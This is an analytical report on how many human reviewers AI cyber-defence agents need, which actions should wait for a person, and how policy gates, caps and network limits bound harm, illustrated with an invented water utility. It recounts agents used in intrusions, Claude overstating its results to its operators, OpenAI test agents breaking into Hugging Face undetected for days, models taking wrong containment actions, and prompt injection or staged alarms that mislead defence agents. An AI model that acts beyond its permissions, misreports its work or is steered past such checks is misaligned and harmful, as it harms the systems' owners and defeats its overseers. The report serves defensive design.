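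At the peak of the attack, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, which was too fast for any defender to review them one at a time. The attackers still breached only a few of their roughly thirty targets. Claude sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results, which slowed them down. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, but outsiders can do little to check this because Anthropic's account rests on its own records of how the attackers used its service.

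#### The Taiwan intrusion of July 2026

On 12 August 2026, the Israeli security company Dream reported that AI agents had broken into the systems of an Asian government, which the *Financial Times* identified as Taiwan's. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1646* dates the attack to 1–4 July 2026. Dream said it had recovered the attackers' roughly 1,400 working files. According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026), the files recorded 12 waves of attack, with up to eight agents working at once on different targets or techniques. The agents mapped 21 connected systems, cracked the passwords of 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. Of those accounts, 84 gave access to further internal systems without another check.

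The agents also revised their plans between waves. They estimated each attack's chance of success, looked up new techniques for the software they had found and discarded seven suspected weaknesses that proved false. They still relied on familiar faults, such as guessable passwords and test features developers had left on.

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed an attack from overseas but described it as a mixture of conventional hacking and AI agents, which does not fit the label "fully autonomous", according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026). Cris Thomas, a researcher at the security company Semgrep, also objected to the label because somebody had to choose the target and set the objective. "There's still a human in there somewhere", he said in Channel NewsAsia's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*.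 Dream declined to share its data with Reuters, so the more detailed claims about the agents' reasoning depend on Dream's own reading of the files.

The campaign lasted days, so a human response was possible in principle. The ministry has said only that its monitoring units detected the activity in July. Taiwan's cybersecurity institute began issuing alerts on 20 July, 16 days after the last recorded attack. If the first alert is a fair guide to when the activity was noticed, most of the delay came before anyone had to make a difficult decision. OpenAI was also slow to notice an intrusion. According to AND Magazine's *AI keeps crossing lines*, its own test agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face on 11–13 July 2026, and OpenAI did not detect this until 19 July.

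### How many reviewers an agent needs

The time condition concerns one action and one available person. If an agent makes many requests, the person may still be busy with earlier ones. The minimum number of reviewers is:

*reviewers ≥ requests per hour × hours per review*

Suppose the utility's agents make 1,200 requests in a busy hour and each review takes two minutes. The utility needs at least 40 reviewers, all working for the entire hour. Around-the-clock cover takes about five employees for each post, so the utility would have to employ about 200 people to approve the agents' work. Reviewing only 5 per cent of the requests, or 60 an hour, would fully occupy two reviewers.

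Even those numbers are too low, because requests do not arrive evenly. When a reviewer has nothing to do for ten minutes, that time is lost, but when ten requests arrive together, the backlog remains. The busier the reviewer, the fewer spare minutes there are to clear it. In the simplest standard model, where requests arrive at random and the length of a review varies widely, the average wait for a single reviewer is:

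*average wait = average review time × u ÷ (1 − u)*

Here *u* is the fraction of the time that the reviewer is busy. If reviews take two minutes on average, a request waits an average of two minutes when the reviewer is busy half the time, 18 minutes at 90 per cent and 38 minutes at 95 per cent. At 100 per cent, the queue keeps growing. If every review took exactly two minutes, the waits would be half as long but would rise in the same way.

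Larger teams can run closer to full capacity because a request goes to whoever is free. Under the same assumptions, 42 reviewers could handle the 1,200 requests with an average wait of less than a minute, while 40 would fall further and further behind. For the 60 sampled requests, a third reviewer brings the average wait to just under a minute. In the time condition, this wait counts as part of the time to notice.

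An intruder can time requests to cause the longest possible delay. If the 90 staged alarms from the earlier example all reach three reviewers at once, a real alarm at the back of the queue waits an hour. Software can send far more requests than that. SiliconANGLE reported that in May 2026 an intruder who had taken over an account with a cloud provider sent nearly 200,000 requests to the provider's AI models in two minutes, until an automatic limit slowed them. One person would need more than 6,600 hours to review those requests at two minutes each.

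Reviewing a random 5 per cent of requests reduces the work, but any given harmful request then has a 95 per cent chance of going unreviewed. An intruder could make 13 harmful requests and still have a better than even chance that no reviewer saw any of them. Random checks can reveal a repeated fault, but they are a poor defence against a single disastrous action. The utility would do better to choose the 5 per cent by how much harm each action could do.

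### Fan-out

Researchers who studied people supervising several robots approached the problem from the other direction and asked how many machines one person can manage. They called this number fan-out. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich of Brigham Young University proposed the measure in 2003, and a version that they published with Jacob Crandall and another colleague in 2005 is:

*fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1*

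Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working properly again. While one robot works alone, the person can attend to others, so the number of robots one person can supervise is neglect time divided by interaction time, plus 1 for the first robot. If an AI agent can safely work alone for 18 minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, one person can supervise ten agents. If it needs the same two minutes of attention after only three minutes, the formula gives 2.5, so the person can supervise only two.

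The result is an upper limit. With ten agents, the person spends two minutes on each in every 20-minute cycle and has no time left, so the queues described above will form. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later lowered the estimates by adding waiting time to the formula, including the time an operator needs to work out again what a vehicle is doing.

Fan-out is harder to apply to agents on a compromised network. The formula suits a robot that gradually drifts off course, but an agent may work perfectly for hours and then erase a server in 20 seconds. The ten agents may also fail together. If they all read from the same falsified log store, they could all need attention at once, and a person who could manage them on an ordinary day would not reach the last one for 18 minutes. The utility should therefore measure neglect time under attack and treat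 agents that share data or credentials as likely to fail together.

### Automation bias and approval fatigue

A reviewer who has two minutes may use them less well than the calculations so far assume, because experiments show that people tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. This tendency is called automation bias. In one of the best-known studies, published by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999, students performed tasks in a simple flight simulator, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to point out, while students without it missed 3 per cent. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although the other instruments showed that it was wrong.

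Wrong suggestions can also mislead professionals. In a study published in 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans after showing them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right about 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figure fell from about 80 per cent to 20 per cent. Expertise gave some protection, but far too little to make the radiologists an independent check. Neither experiment involved an AI agent or an intruder. An intruder who controls what the reviewer sees could also remove the conflicting evidence that was available to participants in both studies.

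Most data on the supervision of real agents come from Anthropic, which can observe how people use Claude Code. The company reported in March 2026 that users approved 93 per cent of the agent's permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure does not prove that users were careless. Testing that would require a count of the harmful requests they approved.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) compared new and experienced users. New users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interpreted this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary,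 which this report calls moving from being in the loop to being on the loop.

That interpretation is reasonable, but the figures do not show whether the interruptions came in time or stopped anything harmful. The comparison may also partly reflect which users stay with the product. Programmers can often undo an agent's mistake by restoring an earlier version of the code, but the utility cannot take back water it has already supplied.

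Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) are more pessimistic. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, tool requests and results faster than people can read them, and repeatedly asks for approval. Users develop approval fatigue, which means they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Because the agent now does the work, they also get less practice and gradually lose the knowledge they need to recognise a mistake. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar irony of automation, in which the operator of a reliable system is least prepared when it fails and needs a person.

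The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues combines long-established research on automation with newer studies, but includes no new experiment. Some of the newer studies concern chatbots or essay writing rather than the supervision of agents. The evidence that people over-rely on automated advice is fairly strong. The claim that supervising an agent erodes the skill needed to supervise it is plausible, but testing it requires studies that follow the same supervisors over time. Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt more often is some evidence that attention doesn't simply decline with experience, though it doesn't measure skill.

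An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, describes a different difficulty. If a reviewer redoes the agent's work, the organisation loses most of the speed it bought the agent for, but if the reviewer does not, the approval may mean very little. In the article's example, which involves no AI, Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain American government cloud systems and hired people in the United States, called digital escorts, to enter the engineers' changes. ProPublica reported in 2025 that the escorts often lacked the skill to understand what they were entering. In the time condition, the time such a reviewer needs to understand is infinite, however quickly the approval arrives. The article acknowledges that reviewers catch errors in some settings, so the dilemma does not always apply. A reviewer can often check one decisive fact, such as whether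 a hand-tested sample agrees with the sensor, without repeating all of the agent's reasoning.

Mitchell and colleagues propose that developers add deliberate pauses at important decisions and help supervisors understand again what the agent is doing. Employers would rotate supervisors before they tire, train them to recognise fatigue and keep them practising the underlying work. These measures are sensible, but they take time from the people who review the requests. If more careful review takes three minutes per request instead of two, the utility needs at least 60 reviewers for its 1,200 requests instead of 40.

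## Choosing which actions need a human decision

Few water utilities could employ enough people to review 1,200 requests an hour, so managers have to decide in advance which actions will wait for a person. The decision is easy if a wrong action would do little harm or if a potentially harmful action can safely wait, but hard if acting and waiting could both do serious damage.

### Sorting actions

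Four properties of an action matter most. The first is reversibility, and an action counts as reversible only if staff have undone it in practice without relying on systems an intruder may control. The second is reach, the number of machines, people or later decisions the action affects. The third is severity, the worst plausible result of a mistake. The fourth is how long a person has before the action, or delaying it, does lasting harm.

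The table sorts some actions of the utility's two agents. All the entries are illustrative.

| Action | Reversible? | Reach | Severity of a mistake | Time available | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence agent searches logs | Nothing to undo | None | Negligible | Unlimited | Full autonomy |
| Defence agent isolates one office workstation | Yes, in minutes | One employee | Low | Less than half an hour before an average intruder moves on | Full autonomy, within a cap |
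| Defence agent revokes a plant operator's account | Yes, but the operator may need it meanwhile | Possibly the whole plant | High | Minutes | Human in the loop |
| Defence agent erases an infected server | No | Everyone who uses the server | High | Hours, if the server is already isolated | Human in the loop |
| Defence agent disconnects plant control | Yes, over several hours | The whole plant | Very high | About half an hour | Human in the loop, with a fallback |
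| Operations agent changes a pump's speed within its normal range | Yes, in minutes | One pumping station | Low | An hour | Human on the loop |
| Operations agent changes the chlorine dose within an approved range | Yes, until the water leaves the tank | All customers | Moderate | Four hours, against a response time of 115 minutes | Human on the loop |
| Operations agent changes the dose beyond that range | Yes, until the water leaves the tank | All customers | Very high | Hours, if the present dose is safe | Human in the loop |
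| Operations agent raises an alarm limit | Yes, but nobody may notice the need | Every later warning | High | Unlimited | Human in the loop |

A quick, reversible action can give people time to decide whether to take an irreversible one. Once the defence agent has isolated an infected server, the intruder can no longer use it, and an engineer can take all morning to decide whether to erase it. The table sets strict rules for raising an alarm limit, even though the change looks minor, because it could hide later mistakes.

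Sorting actions one at a time is not enough, because steps that are harmless alone can do harm together. Isolating one control-room computer is a nuisance if the operators can move to the next desk, but isolating all the computers leaves the operators unable to monitor the plant.

### Acting now or waiting

Suppose the defence agent sees signs of an attack and can either respond at once or wait for a person to check. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *C* the cost of responding to a false alarm, and *L* the extra loss from waiting during a real attack. Responding at once costs *C* if the alarm is false, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. Waiting costs *L* if the attack is real, so its expected cost is *p* × *L*. Immediate action is cheaper when:

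*p > C ÷ (C + L)*

As an illustration, suppose isolating a healthy workstation costs the utility $200 and waiting during a real attack costs $20,000. Isolating the workstation then has the lower expected cost if the probability of an attack is above a threshold of 200 ÷ 20,200, or about 1 per cent. If disconnecting plant control by mistake costs $500,000 and waiting during a real attack costs $2 million, the threshold is 20 per cent.

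At a probability of 5 per cent, isolating the workstation at once is better than waiting, because the expected cost is $190 rather than $1,000. For plant control, waiting is better, with an expected cost of $100,000 compared with $475,000 for disconnecting it at once.

The loss *L* depends on the length of the wait. If the $2 million assumes a half-hour wait, the loss might be $250,000 when an operator in the control room can answer in five minutes, which raises the threshold to 67 per cent. If nobody will answer until morning, the loss might be $9.5 million, which lowers the threshold to 5 per cent. An organisation that can reach a competent person quickly therefore has less reason to let its agent act alone.

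The formula leaves out the reviewer's time and assumes the reviewer is always right. It also compares average costs, which works for losses the utility can absorb many times but works poorly for a single loss that could close the utility or poison its customers. The managers may reasonably refuse to put a price on such a loss.

### When the intruder influences the estimate

The agent has to estimate the probability *p* from alarms and logs, and an intruder may be able to write to both. Suppose that in past records 30 out of every 100 alarms of a certain pattern came from real attacks on plant control. The agent estimates 30 per cent, which is above the 20 per cent threshold, and disconnects the plant. If intruders now stage 100 more alarms of the same pattern for every 100 that would have occurred anyway, only 30 out of 200, or 15 per cent, come from real attacks. The agent should then wait,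 but it still estimates 30 per cent because its records come from a time when nobody staged alarms.

A staged alarm shows that an intruder is present, but disconnecting plant control may do nothing to stop an intruder who wanted the disconnection. So *p* in the formula has to be the probability of an attack that this particular response would stop. An intruder can also lower the estimate of *p* by hiding evidence, which makes the agent wait when it should act.

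Experiments suggest that some language models respond too readily, even with little encouragement. In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) gave four models simulated logs, alerts and emails from an attack that began with a phishing message and progressed over 15 steps. The models could isolate machines, block internet domains and reset accounts, and each played 40 episodes. GPT-5.2 typically first acted at step 4, and took at least one wrong containment action in 82.5 per cent of its episodes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 waited until about step 11, and took at least one wrong action in 45 per cent. Every model identified the real threat when it acted, but also acted against targets that were not part of the attack. No model checked trusted evidence about the target before more than 54 per cent of its containment actions.

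Barnes also planted text in the material the models read. Crude commands rarely worked, but text that imitated ordinary security work was more effective. In 15 to 25 per cent of episodes, it led a model to use a name or address found only in the planted text, though some of those uses may have been harmless searches. Barnes expects attackers to write such text to provoke wrong containment, but did not measure how often this would work.

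The models date from late 2025, and newer ones may be more restrained. The scoring penalised wrong actions but not missed attacks, so the results cannot show whether a more cautious model would have defended the network better. They do show that an agent can recognise an attack correctly and still be a poor judge of when to respond.

### Capping automatic actions

The workstation threshold of 1 per cent is so low that almost any alarm will exceed it. An intruder needs to inflate the estimate only slightly to trigger an isolation, and can do this on one machine after another until the agent has disrupted the utility itself. The formula permits every one of those isolations because it is applied to each separately.

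The utility therefore needs to cap the total number of machines the defence agent can keep isolated at once without approval. Suppose the cap is ten, with no more than one in the control room. If an intruder stages 90 alarms, the agent isolates ten machines at a cost of about $2,000, and a person decides about the rest. The cap must also cover sub-agents, and a policy gate outside the model must enforce it, since an intruder may be able to manipulate the model into ignoring it.

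The simplest cap is on the number of automatic actions, but some mistaken actions do more harm than others. The managers could instead set a daily limit on the total loss that would result if every automatic action were wrong, equal to the most the utility could bear. They would still need separate limits for groups of machines that can replace one another, because losing the last working control-room computer would do far more harm than losing the first.

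A cap can delay the response to a real attack. If ransomware reaches 50 workstations at once, a cap of ten leaves 40 waiting for approval, and at $20,000 each the delay could cost $800,000. An intruder could also stage ten false alarms to use up the cap before starting the real attack. The system should therefore alert a person as soon as the agent reaches the cap, and that person should be able to release healthy machines or raise the cap. They should base the decision partly on evidence the intruder is unlikely to control, such as a phone call from an employee whose files have become unreadable.

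### Defence agents on unfamiliar networks

Even if no intruder interferes, an agent's estimates may be wrong because its new network differs from the one it trained on. Much of the research on this problem concerns agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which software tries many actions in a simulator and receives a numerical reward for good results.

*Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman and Bull, 2025) explains why a cyber defence agent often fits only one network. The agent's neural network has fixed inputs describing each machine and fixed outputs for the actions it can take on each machine. When somebody adds a laptop, the inputs and outputs no longer match the machines on the network, and developers have to rebuild and retrain the agent.

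Their alternative condenses any network into a summary of fixed size. The agent then chooses among five general actions, such as reinstalling "the most compromised host", and ordinary code picks the machine. They report that one trained agent could defend several parts of a simulated network that differed in size and layout. But the code ranks machines by the alerts against them, so an intruder who can trigger false alerts on a healthy machine may be able to choose which machine the agent acts on.

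*Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) claims more broadly that its agent can defend networks it has never seen against attackers who behave in new ways. Other researchers still regard this as unsolved. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) calls the move from simulation to real networks a central challenge. Its tests enlarged a simulated network from 16 machines to 61, compared with 2,000 computers at the invented utility. Training increased in proportion, so the results show more about scale than about transfer.

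More realistic tests have given mixed results. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg and colleagues trained agents in a simulator and then moved them to a network of 37 virtual machines with simulated users. An automated attacker worked for two hours while each agent tried to stop it by shutting down or isolating machines. One trained agent consistently did better than hand-written rules, which stopped the attacker but caused heavy disruption because they responded to every alert.

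Five people with experience of reading logs did the same task and had the lowest overall cost, mainly because they handled false alarms better. The test was limited to those five people and a single automated attacker, but the result supports keeping people involved where false alarms are expensive and there is time to check them.

*FOE-Dreamer* (2026) trains its agent on an emulated company network that runs real software, which avoids the move from simulator to network. This removes one source of error, but the emulated network had no real users or attackers.

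Language-model agents do not need retraining whenever a laptop joins the network, but they have other weaknesses. In *BlueSTAR*, Boboila, Cadet and colleagues (2026) point out that raw logs arrive faster than current models can read them, and that a model with unrestricted actions is an operational risk. Their design uses fixed rules for familiar threats and a language model for attacks that require evidence from several sources over time. They report success against stolen passwords, simultaneous attackers and attacks on physical processes. They also count the disruption from defensive actions in the agent's score. Any organisation that wants to estimate *C* would have to count this disruption too.

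*Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, by Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point (2026), describes these weaknesses as part of a wider "control deficit", meaning that agents' abilities are growing faster than people's means of controlling them. It argues that technical weaknesses, lack of trust, missing rules and the usefulness of the same tools to attackers all make one another worse. Operators don't trust agents they cannot understand, so organisations delay using them. Regulators then lack the experience to write good rules, while attackers adopt the technology anyway and increase the pressure to deploy it too soon.

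Dotterrer and colleagues call for simulators that give agents the incomplete, delayed information real defenders have, designs that adapt to changing networks, and explanations that operators can use. They also consider how much humans should check an open problem, because checking every action removes the speed advantage and checking too rarely lets errors accumulate. They based these conclusions on three months of expert discussions and a reading of the literature, not on new experiments. Their diagnosis is plausible, but they don't give the utility a number for how often people should check.

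### Three positions on human review

The article in The Cipher Brief argues that human decisions can be too slow to keep up with attackers. It cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first observed use in an attack. According to the tracker, that time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. If an attacker needs only hours to exploit a flaw, a repair that waits for human review may come too late.

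The author wants people to keep making most decisions, with rules that distinguish reversible actions from irreversible ones and contained effects from uncontained ones. If reviewers approve whatever they see, the organisation should either narrow the task until a person can really judge it, or admit that the agent is autonomous and design the safeguards accordingly.

The threshold formula supports this advice. If a reviewer approves a fraction *a* of false alarms, waiting avoids only *C* × (1 − *a*), which replaces *C* in the formula. For plant control, a reviewer who approves half of all false alarms lowers the threshold from 20 per cent to 11 per cent. If the reviewer approves all of them, the threshold is zero and waiting has no benefit. But the tracker measures how quickly attackers exploit known flaws, which matters most for repairs and is little help in deciding how fast the utility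 should disconnect its plant.

In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Burak Oktenli, who studies authority over autonomous systems, argues that if an agent finishes an action before anyone can intervene, the commander is responsible for a decision he or she never made. He also argues that safeguards inside the model are not enough, because an enemy who can influence its inputs may get it to treat a forbidden action as allowed.

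Oktenli proposes that a mechanism outside the model should authorise each action, and that the required authority should depend on what the action could damage. Before a high-stakes action, the system would pause for a fixed period and abort if no authorisation arrived. Low-stakes, reversible actions could go ahead without a person. This keeps much of the speed that the Cipher Brief author wants, provided that somebody has sorted the actions well. He is mainly concerned with weapons, for which an aborted strike is usually safer than a mistaken one, but in network defence aborting is not always the safer choice.

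In *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, written for the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2025) defend a slower pace for its own sake. They argue that human commanders are valuable partly because they choose when to speed up and when to slow down. Systems built for speed may fall into cycles of action and reaction, especially if the opponent also has autonomous systems, and the conflict may escalate before anyone understands it. Annett and Giordano want AI to support human judgment and consider agents unsuitable as the main drivers of military command.

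Their essay concerns military command, not computer networks, and presents no experiment. But the same cycle could occur at the utility if an intruder's agent kept adjusting its staged alarms to the defence agent's responses. A pause after the tenth isolation would give somebody a chance to ask why so many machines are failing. The argument's weakness is that a pause slows only the defender, and ransomware will go on encrypting files while people think.

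All three positions allow for human judgment about grave and irreversible acts. They differ most over what should happen when a grave decision is urgent and the person responsible has not answered.

### When inaction helps the intruder

Oktenli says the system should abort. Aborting works well when the action is erasing a server, since the server can still be erased later. It also works for a large change in the chlorine dose, as long as the current dose is safe. But if a falsified sensor has already led the agent to raise the dose too far, aborting the change lets the harm continue.

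The rule is weakest for containment, because an intruder who can block approvals can then prevent it. The intruder can also delay permission to disconnect plant control, extending the wait from half an hour to a whole night. In the illustrative figures, this longer wait lowers the threshold for acting from 20 per cent to 5 per cent.

Acting by default has the opposite flaw, since an intruder could shut down plant control by staging an alarm and blocking any objection. The utility can reduce both risks by preparing a smaller action for when nobody answers. For example, the agent could cut the link between the office network and the plant for 30 minutes while local controllers and staff keep the water running. This stops an intruder who is working through that link, and if the alarm is false, it causes much less disruption than disconnecting plant control. The agent would also need to alert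 people through an out-of-band channel. The fallback must count towards the cap, or an intruder could trigger it every half-hour.

A smaller action is not always available, and disconnecting the plant network would not remove an intruder who is already inside it. For each urgent action, the managers therefore have to compare the harm if an intruder blocks the approval with the harm if an intruder stages an alarm to trigger the action, and choose the default before an incident. It is better to default to a state that staff have shown they can cope with than to default to inaction, although the two are often the same.

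### What official guidance recommends

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance published guidance advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The agencies say that system designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. Designers or operators should classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and require human approval for high-impact ones, such as resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. A person should also review any request to delete logs.

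The agencies suggest having several agents approve actions of moderate risk. High-stakes actions would also need a person's approval. Approval by several agents is a weak safeguard if they all read the same falsified logs.

The agencies give no threshold for "low-risk" or "high-impact", and their criteria don't account for time. They advise that an uncertain agent should stop and refer the matter to a person, but don't say what it should do if that person cannot answer before an intruder does serious damage. On a strict reading, the utility's operations agent should not control chemical dosing at all, which is a defensible conclusion.

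The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) returned to the subject in a notice on 24 July 2026, after OpenAI's test agents had broken into Hugging Face. It said that agents could greatly strengthen cyber defence, and encouraged organisations to keep exploring them. It advised organisations to start with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and expand an agent's autonomy as their confidence grows. It also said that people should approve "high-impact or sensitive actions" and be able to halt an agent and, where necessary, reverse what it has done. The notice does not define "high-impact" or "sensitive", and sets no test for when confidence has grown enough to justify more autonomy.

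More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI companies, government institutes and academics, took part in an international consensus that came out of a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They accept that people cannot approve every step of a long task, and recommend human decisions at defined points that depend on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. They also recognise the problem of approval fatigue. Organisations could relax the approval requirements as an agent proves reliable.

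That proposal is attractive for ordinary work, but an agent's reliability in quiet months is weak evidence of how it will behave during an attack, as the staged alarms example showed. An intruder could leave the agent alone until it gained more authority. The contributors do not say how much evidence is enough, and they acknowledge that rules for granting and adjusting autonomy still lag behind practice.

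Under all of these recommendations, people should approve actions with grave or irreversible effects, and organisations should start by giving agents limited authority. None of them includes a method for choosing when both acting and delaying are dangerous. An organisation has to make its own estimates of *C*, *L* and the response time, and record who accepted them.

### What the law requires

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, whose current text took effect on 25 January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every action. It also excludes autonomous cyber capabilities and places no duty on a civilian water utility. In the Modern War Institute article, Oktenli argues that the policy states a requirement but provides no mechanism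 to enforce it.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that the law classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain alert to automation bias, override its output and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure. Oversight must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Human approval before each action is one way to meet the duty, but the article does not generally require it.

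The high-risk category includes safety components used in managing water supply. If the utility were in the EU, the operations agent might qualify, depending on whether it protected the plant and people's safety or only ran the process. The Act's recitals exclude components used solely for cybersecurity, so the defence agent probably would not qualify on this ground.

The duty does not yet apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law moved the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Until December 2027, Article 14 does not limit a European utility's choice of which agent actions need a human decision, though other safety and security laws still apply.

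## Limiting what an agent can reach and change

Human approval covers only the actions an agent submits for approval. An intruder who steals the agent's credentials will not submit anything, so the utility also needs limits that hold whatever the model or the intruder does. Designers usually begin with the agent's account, then restrict its network connections, and finally check each action. The order matters because later measures rely on earlier ones. For example, a check cannot apply different rules to two agents that log in under the same name.

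### Identity, permissions and credentials

The utility first gives each agent its own account, which no employee or other agent uses. The logs then show which account carried out each action. If an intruder steals the operations agent's password, staff can cancel that account without stopping the defence agent. Separate accounts do not stop a confused deputy, because it acts under its own account.

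The agent's account should have least privilege, meaning only the permissions its current task requires. In the Australian Signals Directorate's example, a patching agent deleted firewall logs for a malicious employee, which it could do only because its account had permission to delete them.

An agent's tools matter as much as its account. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, consider an assistant that organises the files on a computer. If the assistant has a full command line, any file it reads may contain instructions that lead it to run an attacker's code. Limiting it to a few commands may not be enough, because an attacker can sometimes hide further commands in the inputs to those commands. The utility's defence agent should therefore have a tool that isolates one named machine, and no command line. It would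 still have the permissions its task requires, so an attacker could still trick it into isolating machines by staging alarms.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. The intruders in the Drift case used stolen tokens for at least ten days. If each token had expired after 15 minutes, they would have had to keep stealing new ones. They could probably have taken each new token as it arrived while they were inside Drift's cloud environment, but once they lost access to that environment, their last token would soon have expired. An authority lease similarly gives an agent permission to act for only a short time.

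Accounts are also a risk when nobody is using them. Anthropic cut the number of human and automated accounts with permanent access to its model files and customer data, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### Network segments and outbound connections

A segment is a part of the network that firewalls separate from the rest. The utility could divide its 2,000 computers into 40 segments of 50 and run a separate copy of the defence agent, with its own account, in each. An intruder who takes over one copy can then reach only 50 machines. But segments give little protection if one central system can send commands to all of them, and Volt Typhoon attacked systems of this kind. If every copy of the agent works through the same fleet-management system, an intruder who controls that system can still reach all 2,000 machines.

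The utility should also block outbound connections by default and allow only those to a short list of approved destinations. This makes it harder for an intruder to send stolen data out or for an agent to download a malicious software package. It does not prevent damage inside the network, such as a wrong chlorine dose, and data can still leave through an approved destination.

The list has to cover indirect routes too. A server that fetches software updates for other machines usually has internet access, and a machine that can send it requests may be able to use that access. Designers who check only each machine's direct connections will miss this route.

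### The policy gate

A policy gate is a check outside the AI model that allows, delays or refuses each action the agent requests. At the utility, the model would output a request that names an action, a target and a value, and the agent's software would pass it to the gate. The gate would run on a separate machine with its own administrators. It would identify the agent, compare the request with written rules and running totals, then refuse it, hold it for a person to review or carry it out. Only the gate would hold the credentials for the tools, so the agent could not bypass it.

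The same gate rule stops a forbidden action whether the cause was prompt injection, a false note in memory or a tampered model. The gate is much less useful against falsified data. If a sensor reads half a milligram low, the agent may request a higher dose that is still within the approved range, and the gate will allow it. For such actions, the gate could also require evidence from another source, such as a recent water test that an operator entered by hand.

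People can write the rules in advance or generate them for each task. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) describes Progent, a system that uses a language model to derive a least-privilege policy from the user's trusted request and then enforces it on every later tool call. Staff don't have to write rules for every task, but a generated policy that is too broad gives the agent permissions it doesn't need.

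Some companies use a second AI model to judge requests. Anthropic has built a classifier for its test environments that blocks escape attempts before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A classifier may recognise misuse that nobody thought to forbid, but an attacker may be able to influence the text it reads. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider such filters useful but say they offer no guarantee, and researchers have defeated many of them by adapting their attacks to the particular filter. The utility should therefore write its most important limits in ordinary code and use a classifier only to supplement them.

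### Bounding the harm

Once a gate counts actions, the utility can calculate the most an agent could change before somebody stops it. The number of machines changed is at most the smallest of:

- the number of machines the agent can reach
- the number of changes allowed per minute × the minutes needed to stop the agent
- the cap on total changes without approval

Suppose, for illustration, that the utility needs 30 minutes to stop a misbehaving agent and that, without a rate limit, the agent could change every machine it can reach in that time.

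| Limits in force | Most machines changed |
|---|---|
| None, with access to the whole network | 2,000 |
| Access to one segment of 50 | 50 |
| One segment, and one change a minute | 30 |
| One segment, one change a minute, and a cap of ten without approval | 10 |

If each mistaken isolation costs $200, as in the earlier example, the worst case falls from $400,000 with no limits to $6,000 with the segment and the rate limit, and to $2,000 with the cap.

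The calculation assumes that the gate is intact, that every change passes through it, and that each change affects one machine. If an intruder controls the gate or holds a credential that works without it, the only limit is what the network allows, which may be all 2,000 machines. A single command to the fleet-management system or the domain controller may also affect every computer, so the gate has to count affected machines rather than commands.

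The stop time includes the time to notice the problem, which is the hardest part to estimate. OpenAI took eight days to detect its test agents' break-in at Hugging Face. In that time, an agent limited to one change a minute could make more than 11,000 changes, so the rate limit would not protect any of the 50 machines. A cap on the total number of changes would still protect some of them, because it works even if nobody notices the problem. Both the rate limit and the cap must count changes made by sub-agents, or an agent could start ten sub-agents and make ten changes a minute.

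Tight limits also slow a genuine defence. At one change a minute, the agent needs 50 minutes to isolate a whole segment, while an average criminal intruder moves to another machine in 29 minutes. The utility could let the agent isolate office laptops faster, because staff can quickly reverse that, and keep the slow rate for actions such as erasing servers.

### Harmless steps that add up to harm

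A gate that checks each request separately can approve every step of a harmful sequence. Suppose a rule allows the operations agent to change the chlorine dose by up to 5 per cent at a time. After 15 increases of 5 per cent, the dose has more than doubled, although the agent never broke the rule. The gate can prevent this by comparing each new dose with the last one a person approved. With a 20 per cent limit on the total change, the gate blocks the fourth increase.

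Sequences of different actions are harder to catch. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that is allowed only to search for files and move them. Planted text could still lead it to find sensitive files and copy them to a public network drive. Each command is ordinary, but combining them causes harm. A gate could stop this if it recorded what the agent had read. For instance, after the agent had opened the utility's control-system diagrams, the gate could block it from writing to any shared drive or sending messages outside until the task ended.

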